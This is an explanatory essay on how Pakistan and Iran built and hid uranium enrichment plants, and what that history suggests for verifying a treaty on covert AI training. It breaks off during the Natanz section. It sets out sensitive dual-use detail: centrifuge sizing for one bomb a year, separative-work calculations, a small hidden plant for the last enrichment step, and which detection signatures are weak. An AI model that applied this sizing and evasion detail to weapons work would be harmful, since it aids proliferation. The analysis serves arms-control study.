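# Secret pilot plants and open expansion in nuclear weapons programs, and what they suggest about covert AI training

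## What makes an enrichment plant hard to hide?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, and nuclear weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. The same machines can make both, so a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for weapons. Several governments that wanted bombs have built enrichment plants in secret, the best known being Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. All three started with small numbers of machines out of public view and later ran larger plants that the rest of the world knew about.

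That pattern now interests people outside nuclear policy. Some researchers want international agreements to restrict the training of powerful AI models, and any such agreement would have to deal with states that train models in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections for guidance on how states might check compliance. If secret enrichment had to stay small, secret AI training might too. That inference is only as reliable as the nuclear history behind it, which depends on what an enrichment plant is and how much of it outsiders can see.

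### Centrifuges and cascades

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. The spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, and two streams come out, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer.

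A single centrifuge accomplishes very little, so engineers link centrifuges into cascades, where machines in series raise the enrichment and machines in parallel raise the flow. Even with first-generation machines, the gas needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Gaseous diffusion, the older method, separated the isotopes so weakly that the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages, going by the figures in Bernstein (2001), *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. Diffusion plants were among the largest roofed buildings in the world, but centrifuge plants can be smaller.

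### What "hidden plants stay small" could mean

People who draw a lesson from Pakistan, Iran and North Korea may have any of three claims in mind.

- **The size claim** is a plain description: the plants that stayed secret were small.
- **The exposure claim** adds a cause. As a plant grows, it needs more parts, more concrete and more people, until outsiders notice, so that growth itself ends the secrecy.
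- **The choice claim** puts the decision with the owner. A government that wants a big plant gives up secrecy on purpose, because openness makes the expansion easier or has some use of its own.

Any one of the size, exposure and choice claims can easily be true without the others. If a defector revealed a plant of two hundred machines, the size claim would still hold, but growth would have had nothing to do with the exposure. If a government unveiled a plant that no foreign agency had found, that would support the choice claim and count against the exposure claim. The size claim also has a weakness because nobody can count the plants that are still hidden, so a large one that no outsider ever found would be missing from the record.

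Secrecy also comes in degrees, and a ladder of five rungs keeps them apart:

1. *Unknown.* No outsider knows that the plant exists.
2. *Known but denied.* Foreign intelligence services have found it, and the owner denies it or says nothing.
3. *Exposed.* Journalists, exiles or a foreign government have made the plant public, and the owner still does not admit to it.
4. *Acknowledged.* The owner admits to the plant, whatever purpose it gives for it.
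5. *Declared.* The owner has reported the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, and lets its inspectors in.

A plant on the first three rungs is covert, since its owner is still trying to hide it, successfully or not, and a plant on the last two is overt. Plants can skip rungs, and states can slide back down. Iran had declared enrichment plants in 2024, yet in June of that year France, Germany and the United Kingdom stated that the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. A state can also have plants on different rungs at once, such as a declared plant in one place and a hidden workshop in another. The useful evidence in each case is when a plant reached each rung and how many machines it had by then.

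IAEA inspectors do two very different jobs. At declared sites, the state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the site under surveillance. Baker describes finding undeclared sites as closer to detective work on a small budget. National intelligence services volunteer tips, the agency adds its own limited information, and inspectors then try to look at any suspected site. They do this much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes such visits politically easier.

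The older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the rules. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system since then, though a failure that nobody discovered would not be counted. The same caveat applies to the size claim.

### How big is a bomb-sized plant?

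Specialists express the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU, and the capacity of a plant in SWU per year. Despite the name, the unit does not measure energy. Take a plant that turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, which the industry calls tails. Let the uranium-235 fractions of the three be xF, xP and xW. With masses in kilograms, the separative work is

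SWU = P × V(xP) + W × V(xW) − F × V(xF)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

The physicist Paul Dirac derived the "value function", V, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one. The formula therefore gives the value that a plant adds by separating a pile of uranium into a more enriched pile and a less enriched one.

Now take 25 kg of uranium at 90%, made from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails at 0.3%. Conservation of mass fixes the feed:

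F = 25 × (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg, which leaves W ≈ 5,431 kg.

The values are V(0.9) ≈ 1.758, V(0.003) ≈ 5.771 and V(0.00711) ≈ 4.869, so

SWU ≈ 25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,800.

Inspectors use a slightly larger amount for one bomb's worth, the "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235. That is the uranium-235 in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes some 5,400 SWU to produce. A round figure of 5,000 SWU is close enough for either amount.

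The size of the plant needed depends partly on the tails, the uranium-235 left in the waste. A state with few enrichment machines but plenty of uranium can extract less of the uranium-235 from each kilogram and discard the rest. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) calculated that producing the same 25 kg of highly enriched uranium takes about 3,500 separative work units (SWU) and 20 tonnes of uranium with tails at 0.6%, or 7,000 SWU and less than 4 tonnes with tails at 0.11%. A hidden plant can therefore be smaller if it has a larger supply of uranium gas.

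That much enrichment would take about 6,000 of Iran's first model, the IR-1, running for a year at Iran Watch's estimate of about 0.8 SWU per machine, or about 5,300 at 0.9 SWU. The IR-1 is a poor machine, and a better operator would need fewer. In a 2008 example by Wood and colleagues, 5,904 machines of the Pakistani design on which Iran based the IR-1 produce more than 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, after a third of them are rearranged for the purpose. That is between two and three SWU per machine. Iran never got close to this, so 5,000 or so is a fair count for an early Iranian-style plant and a high one for a competent program.

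A power reactor needs vastly more. A typical large one takes 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, according to acamedia.info's *Uranium Enrichment*, an old copy of a page by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Side by side, with tails at 0.3% throughout:

| | One bomb a year | Fuel for one large reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Separative work per year | about 4,800 SWU | 100,000 SWU or more |
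| Natural uranium per year | about 5.5 tonnes | about 180 tonnes |
| Machines at 0.9 SWU each | about 5,300 | about 111,000 |
| Average power, efficient machines (50 kWh per SWU) | about 27 kW | about 570 kW |
| Average power, poor machines (240 kWh per SWU) | about 130 kW | about 2,700 kW |

A plant sized to make a bomb is about twenty times smaller. Commercial enrichment is far larger than either. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists world capacity of about 63 million SWU a year for 2025, enough for thousands of bombs.

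A "small" enrichment plant can be one that is small next to a commercial plant, or a pilot plant of up to about a thousand machines. A thousand machines producing 0.9 SWU a year each would need more than five years to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, from natural uranium. A state that keeps a secret plant at pilot scale, with machines like these, is mostly learning how to enrich. A state that wants a bomb a year has to hide several thousand of them, or a smaller number of more productive ones.

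Most of the enrichment effort comes early. Of the 4,800 SWU, about 3,500 go into raising natural uranium to 3.5%, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel, because the plant has to process tonnes of material to get there. Going from there to 90% takes only about 1,350 SWU. A state with a large declared plant and a stock of reactor-grade gas has therefore already done most of the work, and Wood and colleagues show two ways to finish. The state can run that gas back through the declared machines and start making weapons-grade uranium within days, which specialists call breakout. Or it can move the gas to a hidden plant that does only the last step, in a building as small as 500 square meters. A plant big enough to fuel a single reactor could make material for dozens of weapons a year. A state that says it wants reactor fuel has a lawful reason to own such a plant, so building openly lets it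 acquire far more capacity than it needs for a bomb.

### The signs that give a plant away

The first trace of a secret enrichment program is often a purchase. Enrichment takes vacuum components and special corrosion-resistant materials, and Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, note that this trade usually leaves a trail that intelligence services and export-control officials can follow. Some governments keep watch lists to spot suspicious combinations of orders. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, want more governments to do so and report that centrifuge goods dominate the known cases of illicit nuclear trade.

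The trail of purchases starts with the first centrifuge and grows with each one added, since five thousand centrifuges need five thousand sets of parts. It depends at least as much on how much a state can make at home as on the size of the plant. Sellers can also expose a program. When the Khan network, the supply ring around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, offered Iraq centrifuge parts and blueprints, Iraq declined because it feared a sting.

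An observer can learn much less from the buildings. Wood and colleagues point out that centrifuges can sit in a hall that looks like any other industrial building, and Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant of equal capacity. But a state that fears air strikes will want to bury its machines, and excavation and heavy concrete are visible from above while the work lasts. Henderson (2006) recounts in *Assessing the Iranian Nuclear Threat with Reference to Pakistan's Experience* that in 1987 American satellites spotted workers pouring a thick concrete floor at Golra, near Islamabad, and analysts concluded that Pakistan was preparing another centrifuge hall. The visibility of such work depends as much on how well the plant is protected against bombs as on its size. A plant sized to enrich uranium for a bomb might attract no attention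 in an ordinary warehouse.

A small enrichment plant needs few workers, which lowers the chance of a leak, but one person who talks can be enough to expose a program, and programs have people who could do so from the beginning. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission had the contractor Union Carbide develop a centrifuge. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 had learned to make every component in-house and run a working cascade, according to a history compiled by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The same documents show that one of the early US sources on the Soviet centrifuge effort was a returned German prisoner of war, apparently a machinist, who supplied a diagram of a centrifuge and the names of scientists. American intelligence later found Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet machine as a prisoner,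 and the commission hired him to rebuild it in Virginia.

Electricity use is a weak sign of a centrifuge plant, although it is the sign outsiders tend to expect. Modern machines use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so producing 4,800 SWU a year takes 240,000 kilowatt-hours. That is an average draw of 27 kilowatts, about as much as two dozen American homes. Early machines use more. Bernstein puts centrifuges in general at a tenth of diffusion's 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which raises the average draw to 130 kilowatts. The highest estimate, four megawatts for a small plant, comes from a study that Union Carbide wrote in 1960, before anyone there had run a cascade. An ordinary factory can use that much. The same study estimated that diffusion would need hundreds or even thousands of megawatts.

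Nor does the heat show up from space. Wood and colleagues give a typical centrifuge plant about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food-service business, against 10,000 for diffusion, and they call infrared detection impossible. Scaling up barely helps the observer. Even a plant for a whole power reactor would draw no more than a few megawatts. (Large AI data centers, which turn huge amounts of electricity into heat, are far easier to spot this way.)

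Traces of uranium are strong evidence once inspectors know where to look, but they are of little use for finding a plant from far away. Inspectors who got into Iran's sites after 2002 found particles of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out that could be collected from a distance. According to Kemp's 2008 paper, there was no publicly known way to identify such a plant from more than a few kilometers away.

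Kemp suggested looking instead for the conversion plant that makes UF6, the gas centrifuges need. Conversion plants run above atmospheric pressure, so they leak. Escaped UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, which does not occur naturally in the atmosphere. Kemp modeled a plant big enough to supply one bomb a year and, using the leak rate of an American facility from the 1960s, estimated that it would release about 10 grams of UF6 a day. He then traced the plume with real weather data from Texas and found that 200 to 300 kilometers downwind, uranyl fluoride would make up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air.

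Many laboratory methods can reach that sensitivity, but Kemp could not name one certain to work on this compound in such dilute samples. The leak rate also came from a single old plant, and a careful operator could filter the exhaust. His later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), reports that no robust detection system was in use anywhere. Kemp attributes this partly to simple countermeasures and expects long-term verification to rely on other methods. Leaks of this kind would grow roughly in proportion to output, so if they could be measured, they would be one of the few physical signs that favor the exposure claim.

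### Kemp's case against technology controls

Kemp (2014), an MIT professor who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarizes this evidence in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reporting that thirteen of the twenty countries built their plants without outside help and that several others could have.

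Kemp also estimates in his article that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. If so, export controls can slow a determined state but not stop it, and governments would do better to address the reasons states want bombs. But Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must still know how to run a research program, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at that.

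By contrast, Albright and colleagues write that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". This conflicts with Kemp's position less than it seems to, because Kemp and Albright's group count different countries. Kemp includes states such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Albright and colleagues count the states that sought weapons, many of which were poorer and in more of a hurry. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all drew on Khan's designs or parts, but that doesn't show that a more patient state couldn't have built centrifuges alone.

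In a 1960 study, Union Carbide estimated that countries with little industry would need about eight years and help from an advanced country to produce enriched uranium for a bomb. It expected them to have trouble keeping the plant completely secret.

Whether expanding an enrichment plant exposes it depends more on whether the state buys parts abroad than on the physics of enrichment. If it buys abroad, each expansion means more orders, more middlemen and more chances for someone to notice. If it makes its own parts, even a plant big enough for a bomb a year gives outsiders almost nothing to find, so if such plants stayed small or came into the open, the reason would have to be something other than their size. Known smuggling cases can't show how common self-supplied programs are, because a state that bought nothing abroad would not appear in them.

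## What happened at Kahuta?

Pakistan bought its centrifuge parts abroad, and foreign governments discovered its enrichment program by tracing the orders. Only a few machines were running at that point, but Pakistan had already started constructing buildings for several thousand.

### Khan at Urenco

Pakistan's first plan for a bomb used plutonium, and it was fairly public. After Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French firm to buy a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. This account comes from the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary.

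A. Q. Khan brought enrichment to Pakistan. In May 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. The firm gave him far more access than his clearance allowed. According to *Part 1* (2021) of a series on the Khan affair, which summarizes a British government file, Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and took documents home to work on. Nothing in the file suggests that he took the job to spy. India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have changed his mind. The Dutch removed him from centrifuge work in 1975 over security concerns, and that December he returned to Pakistan with copied designs.

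In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of enrichment, separate from the country's atomic energy commission. Khan then built a purchasing operation. *Pakistan's Bomb*, in The Nation, reports that it drew on hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries and used scientists and officers posing as diplomats. The operation grew into the Khan network, which later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and, according to *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004), North Korea.

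### Trial machines and a plan for thousands

Khan's group started at a site beside Islamabad airport, then built a pilot plant at Sihala, on the road to Kahuta. Henderson writes that by 1978 the group had enriched some uranium to 3% at those two sites. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) dates the first enrichment to April 4, 1978, but places it at Kahuta. Henderson's version fits the American documents better, since the buildings at Kahuta were still under construction in January 1979. The number of trial machines is uncertain. In a secret State Department memo, *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Saunders and Pickering (1979) told the Secretary of State only that Pakistan had reportedly got "small numbers" of them to run.

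Satellite photographs of Sihala revealed little. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Possible Pilot Gas Centrifuge Plant at Sihala, Pakistan* (1979) compared images going back to 1971. The site hardly changed until September 1977, but by January 1979 it had four new buildings and at least three renovated ones. The analysts could see fences, a power line and one or two buses, but no equipment or other sign of enrichment. In May 1979 they still called Sihala a "possible" plant under construction, although the uranium that Khan had enriched by 1978 may have come from there.

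The plan for Kahuta was much bigger. Saunders and Pickering reported that Pakistan intended to install 7,000 centrifuges there and had begun to put up the buildings. A 1978 British paper estimated that 10,000 centrifuges could make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, according to its archive's summary, *Page 135 from FCO 372113* (2023). If that meant 90% enrichment, each machine would have supplied about one SWU a year, close to what Iran later got from the same basic design. At that rate, 7,000 machines would make more than enough for one bomb a year. Pakistan started building the production plant before the pilot plant had been shown to work, and kept both secret at the same time.

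### How the orders gave the program away

In 1974 American intelligence agencies judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could run a secret centrifuge program without the United States getting some indication of it. This early form of the exposure claim proved right, but the indications came late.

The first signs came from Pakistan's purchases. In 1977 it bought inverters from the British operation of an American company, Emerson Electric, and then tried to buy more, according to a New York Times report that *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) summarizes. Inverters supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need, but they also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates governments' nuclear export controls, had left them off its list. British officials acted too late to stop the purchase, and the Pakistanis soon learned to make inverters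 themselves. Pakistan also ordered 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them.

American analysts were watching for plutonium. On April 26, 1978, about three weeks after the date Carnegie gives for Pakistan's first enrichment, a CIA study judged that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". The study did not consider enrichment. *Maintain Impediments*, a historian's paper on the discovery, describes how Washington learned first about the "shopping expeditions", then about the plant at Kahuta, and finally about Khan's role. French and British intelligence was crucial.

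The first stage changed little. By mid-September 1978 State Department officials knew that Pakistan was trying to buy centrifuge technology, but they expected it to have enormous trouble making the machines work. In October, after France had cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, they restored the aid that Washington had cut off over that sale a year earlier. Craig's *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (2014) finds that Britain led the diplomacy against the enrichment purchases. In November the British asked other supplier governments to ban inverter exports, and the United States sent a warning to twelve governments. The American warning was the first of about 300 such protests over three years, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011).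 One West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such intentions. In January 1979 the CIA's *Monthly Warning Report* said that Pakistan might already have obtained the main missing components.

### Exposure in 1979

By then the program was on the second rung of the ladder of secrecy, known but denied. On January 24, 1979, the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, met General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. By his own later account, Hummel showed him satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and invited the Americans to send experts anywhere they liked. When Hummel took up the offer, Foreign Ministry officials refused, saying that India did not accept inspections either. In early March Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher went to Pakistan to press the matter. Hummel told British and French diplomats afterward that Zia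 and his foreign minister had not denied the effort to build a bomb but had refused to stop it.

For a few months American officials also wanted to keep the matter quiet. Saunders and Pickering noted that most of the intelligence came from third countries, and officials presumably could not use it in public. They also worried about the Symington Amendment, which barred aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting inspections. They did not want to lose Pakistan while a revolution was under way in Iran and a Communist government had just taken power in Afghanistan. In mid-March the State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation but recommended not telling the Pakistanis right away.

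Newspaper coverage forced the United States to address the program publicly. Stories had appeared in India and Britain, and on March 21, 1979, State Department officials thought they had only a few days before the American press reported it too. On April 6 Washington disclosed that it had cut off Pakistan's aid over the nuclear program, and Kahuta was no longer secret.

Saunders and Pickering had estimated in January that the plant's first thousand machines would need at least two more years, so Pakistan was probably still at pilot scale when the story broke. But the buildings were well along. In June a State Department expert, Robert Gallucci, drove out to Kahuta, took photographs and told the guards that he was on a picnic. The French ambassador tried to visit later that month, and Pakistani security men beat him and his aide severely. Gallucci showed his pictures to Sigvard Eklund, the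 head of the IAEA, who was "deeply shocked" to learn how much Pakistan had already built.

The exposure claim holds for Kahuta only in an altered form. The orders that gave the plant away were probably for a large plant, since a program that wanted only a few hundred centrifuges would hardly need 6,200 tubes. But foreigners noticed these preparations for growth before most of the centrifuges existed, and they might have noticed much later if Pakistan had made its own parts. The choice claim fails for this stage, since Zia denied having the plant even when Hummel confronted him with satellite photographs.

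On April 21, two weeks after the cutoff, Hummel proposed an interim arrangement in which Pakistan would limit enrichment to a "research scale" and accept inspection of its reprocessing work, and the United States would resume aid. No agreement followed, and Pakistan went on building a large enrichment program instead of the small one the United States had offered to accept.

### What declaring Kahuta would have meant

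Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose non-nuclear members promise to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. It had accepted inspection of particular facilities, such as the Karachi power reactor, and Saunders and Pickering advised that none of its international commitments restricted enrichment. The IAEA therefore had no right to ask for access to Kahuta, and Pakistan broke no treaty by refusing it. To reach the fifth rung, "declared", Pakistan would have had to volunteer the plant for inspection. Inspectors would then have seen whether it was enriching uranium beyond reactor grade, so Pakistan would have had to stop making bomb material there or make it under inspection.

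Pakistan had other reasons for secrecy. It needed suppliers to keep selling and the United States to keep paying, and it had reason to fear an attack. In June 1979 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the American ambassador that he would "smash" a Pakistani bomb if Pakistan tested one or prepared to.

Pakistan's open project, a reprocessing plant under a signed contract with France, had not done well either. The United States pressed France for years to drop it, and in 1978 France did so, which Henderson writes gave Khan's work a boost. Saunders and Pickering hoped Zia would find the covert work easier to give up because, unlike the French plant, it had not become an emotional issue in Pakistani politics, but he did not give it up.

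### A known plant grows

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. President Jimmy Carter offered $400 million in assistance, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". By April 1980 the CIA was reporting that officials in Islamabad believed the United States had become reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear capability. Work on Kahuta and its defenses against air strikes was moving fast. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, Congress allowed aid to Pakistan despite the enrichment program.

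The plant began operating around 1980 and had serious trouble starting up. Accounts differ on when it first made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Khan, who had a motive to claim an early success, later said that it could do so by 1982. In 1981, State Department analysts expected that there would not be enough for a test before 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, and a later account cited by the National Security Archive also gives 1983. But American intelligence believed that Kahuta passed 5% enrichment only in 1985 and reached high enrichment in 1986, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001). Khan also said that Pakistan could have exploded a device on three days' notice by August 1984, but this may be weak evidence of Kahuta's output, since Henderson reports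 that China had given Khan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs early that year.

In 1984 Khan announced that Kahuta was producing low-enriched uranium. The same year Zia publicly agreed to an American demand that Pakistan not enrich beyond 5%, a promise that made sense only if Pakistan was enriching. From then at the latest, the plant was on the fourth rung, acknowledged and said to be peaceful. According to Henderson (2009), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Zia told his scientists to ignore the limit. Outsiders could not check because the plant had no inspectors. Pakistanis found a monitoring device disguised as a boulder on a nearby hillside.

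Pakistan lost very little by acknowledging the plant and calling it civilian. By then, the US government had known about it for more than five years, American aid had resumed, and foreign intelligence services had already learned Khan's purpose from the parts trade.

The United States loosened its limits as the plant grew. In 1979 it objected to any enrichment beyond research scale, but in 1984 it asked for a 5% ceiling. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes a dispute within the government over whether to enforce such limits. Some histories describe a private understanding between Reagan and Zia that Pakistan only had to refrain from testing a bomb. In July 1987 American authorities arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, on charges of illegal nuclear purchasing, and officials debated sanctions again. The White House put the Afghan war first, according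 to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). By 1989, in Henderson's account, Pakistan had a small arsenal. Some sanctions took effect in 1990, once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

Nearly all of Kahuta's growth came after its exposure. Henderson estimated in 2009 that the site had 11,000 centrifuges, enough for six to ten bombs a year. At 25 kg of highly enriched uranium per bomb, that implies roughly 2.6 to 4.4 separative work units a year per machine. This is several times what the British had assumed in 1978, so much of the added capacity came from better centrifuges. Pakistan called the program entirely peaceful until May 28, 1998, when it set off five nuclear explosions in Balochistan in response to India's tests earlier that month. Inspectors still had no access to Kahuta after the tests.

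### The new building

In early 2015 workers cleared an old cricket field inside Kahuta's outer wall. That summer government sources told a Washington research institute that Pakistan was bringing in specialized equipment for an extension of its centrifuge program and putting up a building there. IHS Markit, a business-intelligence firm, studied commercial satellite images from September 2015 and April 2016, and The Hindu then reported on the site. *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian) reports that the outside was largely finished by January 2018. The main building is about 285 by 65 meters, twice the area of the largest older building at Kahuta that analysts link to enrichment.

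Albright and colleagues think the building is probably a centrifuge plant. It has one level and 14 identical bays of 15 by 45 meters, and it lacks the tall central bay that a missile factory would need for its crane. If Pakistan packed the bays as tightly as North Korea packed the halls of its Yongbyon plant, they would hold about 13,000 centrifuges. Pakistan had acknowledged the surrounding complex decades earlier, but it had not responded to press reports about this building, which puts the building on the third rung, exposed.

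Pakistan has also announced an enrichment plant, listed in government budgets as the National Fuel Enrichment Plant at Mianwali, in western Punjab. It is to make fuel for power reactors. In 2007 officials described three phases of 100,000 SWU a year each. Each phase would have about twenty times the capacity needed for one bomb a year. By June 2017 the government had spent about 11% of the plant's budget, and its planned opening had slipped from 2018 to 2022. Albright and colleagues searched satellite images of the Mianwali area and could not find the plant. They could not rule out that it was the same project as the building at Kahuta.

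## What happened at Natanz?

Henderson points out that photographs show some Iranian centrifuges identical to Khan's designs. But Iran's legal position was very different from Pakistan's. Unlike Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, Iran had been a member since 1970. Since 1974 it had also had an agreement with the IAEA that obliged it to report its nuclear material and the plants that handled it. Iran therefore had to hide its enrichment program from inspectors who had worked at its sites since the mid-1970s.

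### A workshop in Tehran

Most public knowledge of the hidden years comes from three reports that the IAEA sent to its governing board in June, August and November 2003, all titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran's account changed as the inspectors learned more. In February 2003 Iranian officials told them that the program had started in 1997, relied on published information and had never put uranium gas into a centrifuge. IAEA experts then recognized the machines as an early European design and judged that nobody could have developed them that far without gas tests. In August the officials said the program had started in 1985 and admitted receiving drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and in October they admitted the gas tests.

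From 1985 to 1997 Iran's atomic energy organization did its centrifuge work mostly at its own premises in Tehran. It bought about 2,000 components abroad, and its centrifuges kept crashing, which officials blamed on poor parts. In 1997 it moved the work to the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, also in Tehran, where it learned to make every component itself. In 2002 it moved research and assembly to a new site at Natanz, in central Iran.

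At Kalaye, engineers tested centrifuges with xenon, an inert gas, in 1998 and with uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002. The highest enrichment Iran admitted to was 1.2%, well below the level of reactor fuel. The tests used up 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride from a shipment of about a tonne that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting it. The whole shipment contained roughly 680 kg of uranium, about an eighth of the natural uranium needed for one bomb, so Iran could not have made a bomb from it with any number of centrifuges.

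Even so, Iran tried to hide the Kalaye tests. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one of the gas cylinders was lighter than it should have been, which Iranian officials blamed on leaking valves and summer heat. The same month they kept the inspectors out of one of the Kalaye buildings, saying that nobody had the keys. By the time they allowed sampling, in August, they had altered the premises considerably, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing on Iran's declared inventory. In early October officials told the inspectors that they had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but at the end of the month they presented the machines, which had been at another location in Tehran.

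The IAEA concluded in November that the Kalaye equipment had been suitable for pilot-scale enrichment and that Iran should have declared the workshop. Inspectors learned this by weighing cylinders, swabbing surfaces and repeating their questions, which they could do only because they were in the country and had a reason to look.

### Exposure at a hundred machines

Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) recounts that in the summer of 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an umbrella organization of dissident groups, revealed two hidden sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors use. In September Iran's vice president, Reza Aghazadeh, told the IAEA's annual conference that Iran planned 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked him whether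 Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz. Aghazadeh gave some information and agreed to a visit. The two sides set it for October, but it did not take place until February 21 and 22, 2003.

During that visit Iran declared two plants at Natanz. One was a nearly complete pilot plant with room for about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran had installed over 100 of the casings and expected to install the rest by the end of the year. The other was an industrial plant, still under construction, for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran planned to start installing centrifuges there in early 2005, once the pilot plant had proved the design.

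With first-generation Iranian machines, the pilot plant would have needed more than five years to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, while the industrial plant could have made about nine bombs' worth a year. But the industrial plant would have supplied less than half the fuel for one large reactor, and Aghazadeh had just announced nuclear capacity equal to about six such reactors. Iran could reply that the halls were a first stage. Henderson also doubted the civilian purpose because, in 2009, Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, was to run on Russian fuel, and Iran admitted that it could not yet turn its own enriched uranium into fuel rods.

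Natanz was exposed at almost the same stage as Kahuta, with its pilot plant unfinished and buildings for many thousands of centrifuges going up beside it. This timing gives some support to the exposure claim. Iran kept small-scale centrifuge work out of public view for about 17 years, first at its own offices and then at Kalaye. It decided to build Natanz after 1997, and the site was in the news by 2002. But it isn't publicly settled how the dissident group that revealed Natanz found out about it, and an insider could have told them about a workshop as easily as a construction site. Press reports also described enrichment at Kalaye by early 2003, though the building held no large plant.

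Iran declared Natanz about six months after it was exposed. Pakistan, by contrast, did not acknowledge enriching uranium at Kahuta until five years after the plant became public knowledge, and Kahuta has never had inspectors.

### Did Iran mean to declare the halls?

Iran had started building the industrial halls before the dissidents' disclosure, so the disclosure did not cause the expansion. It may only have brought forward an announcement that Iran was going to make anyway, which would support the choice claim. Iran's legal defense is consistent with this.

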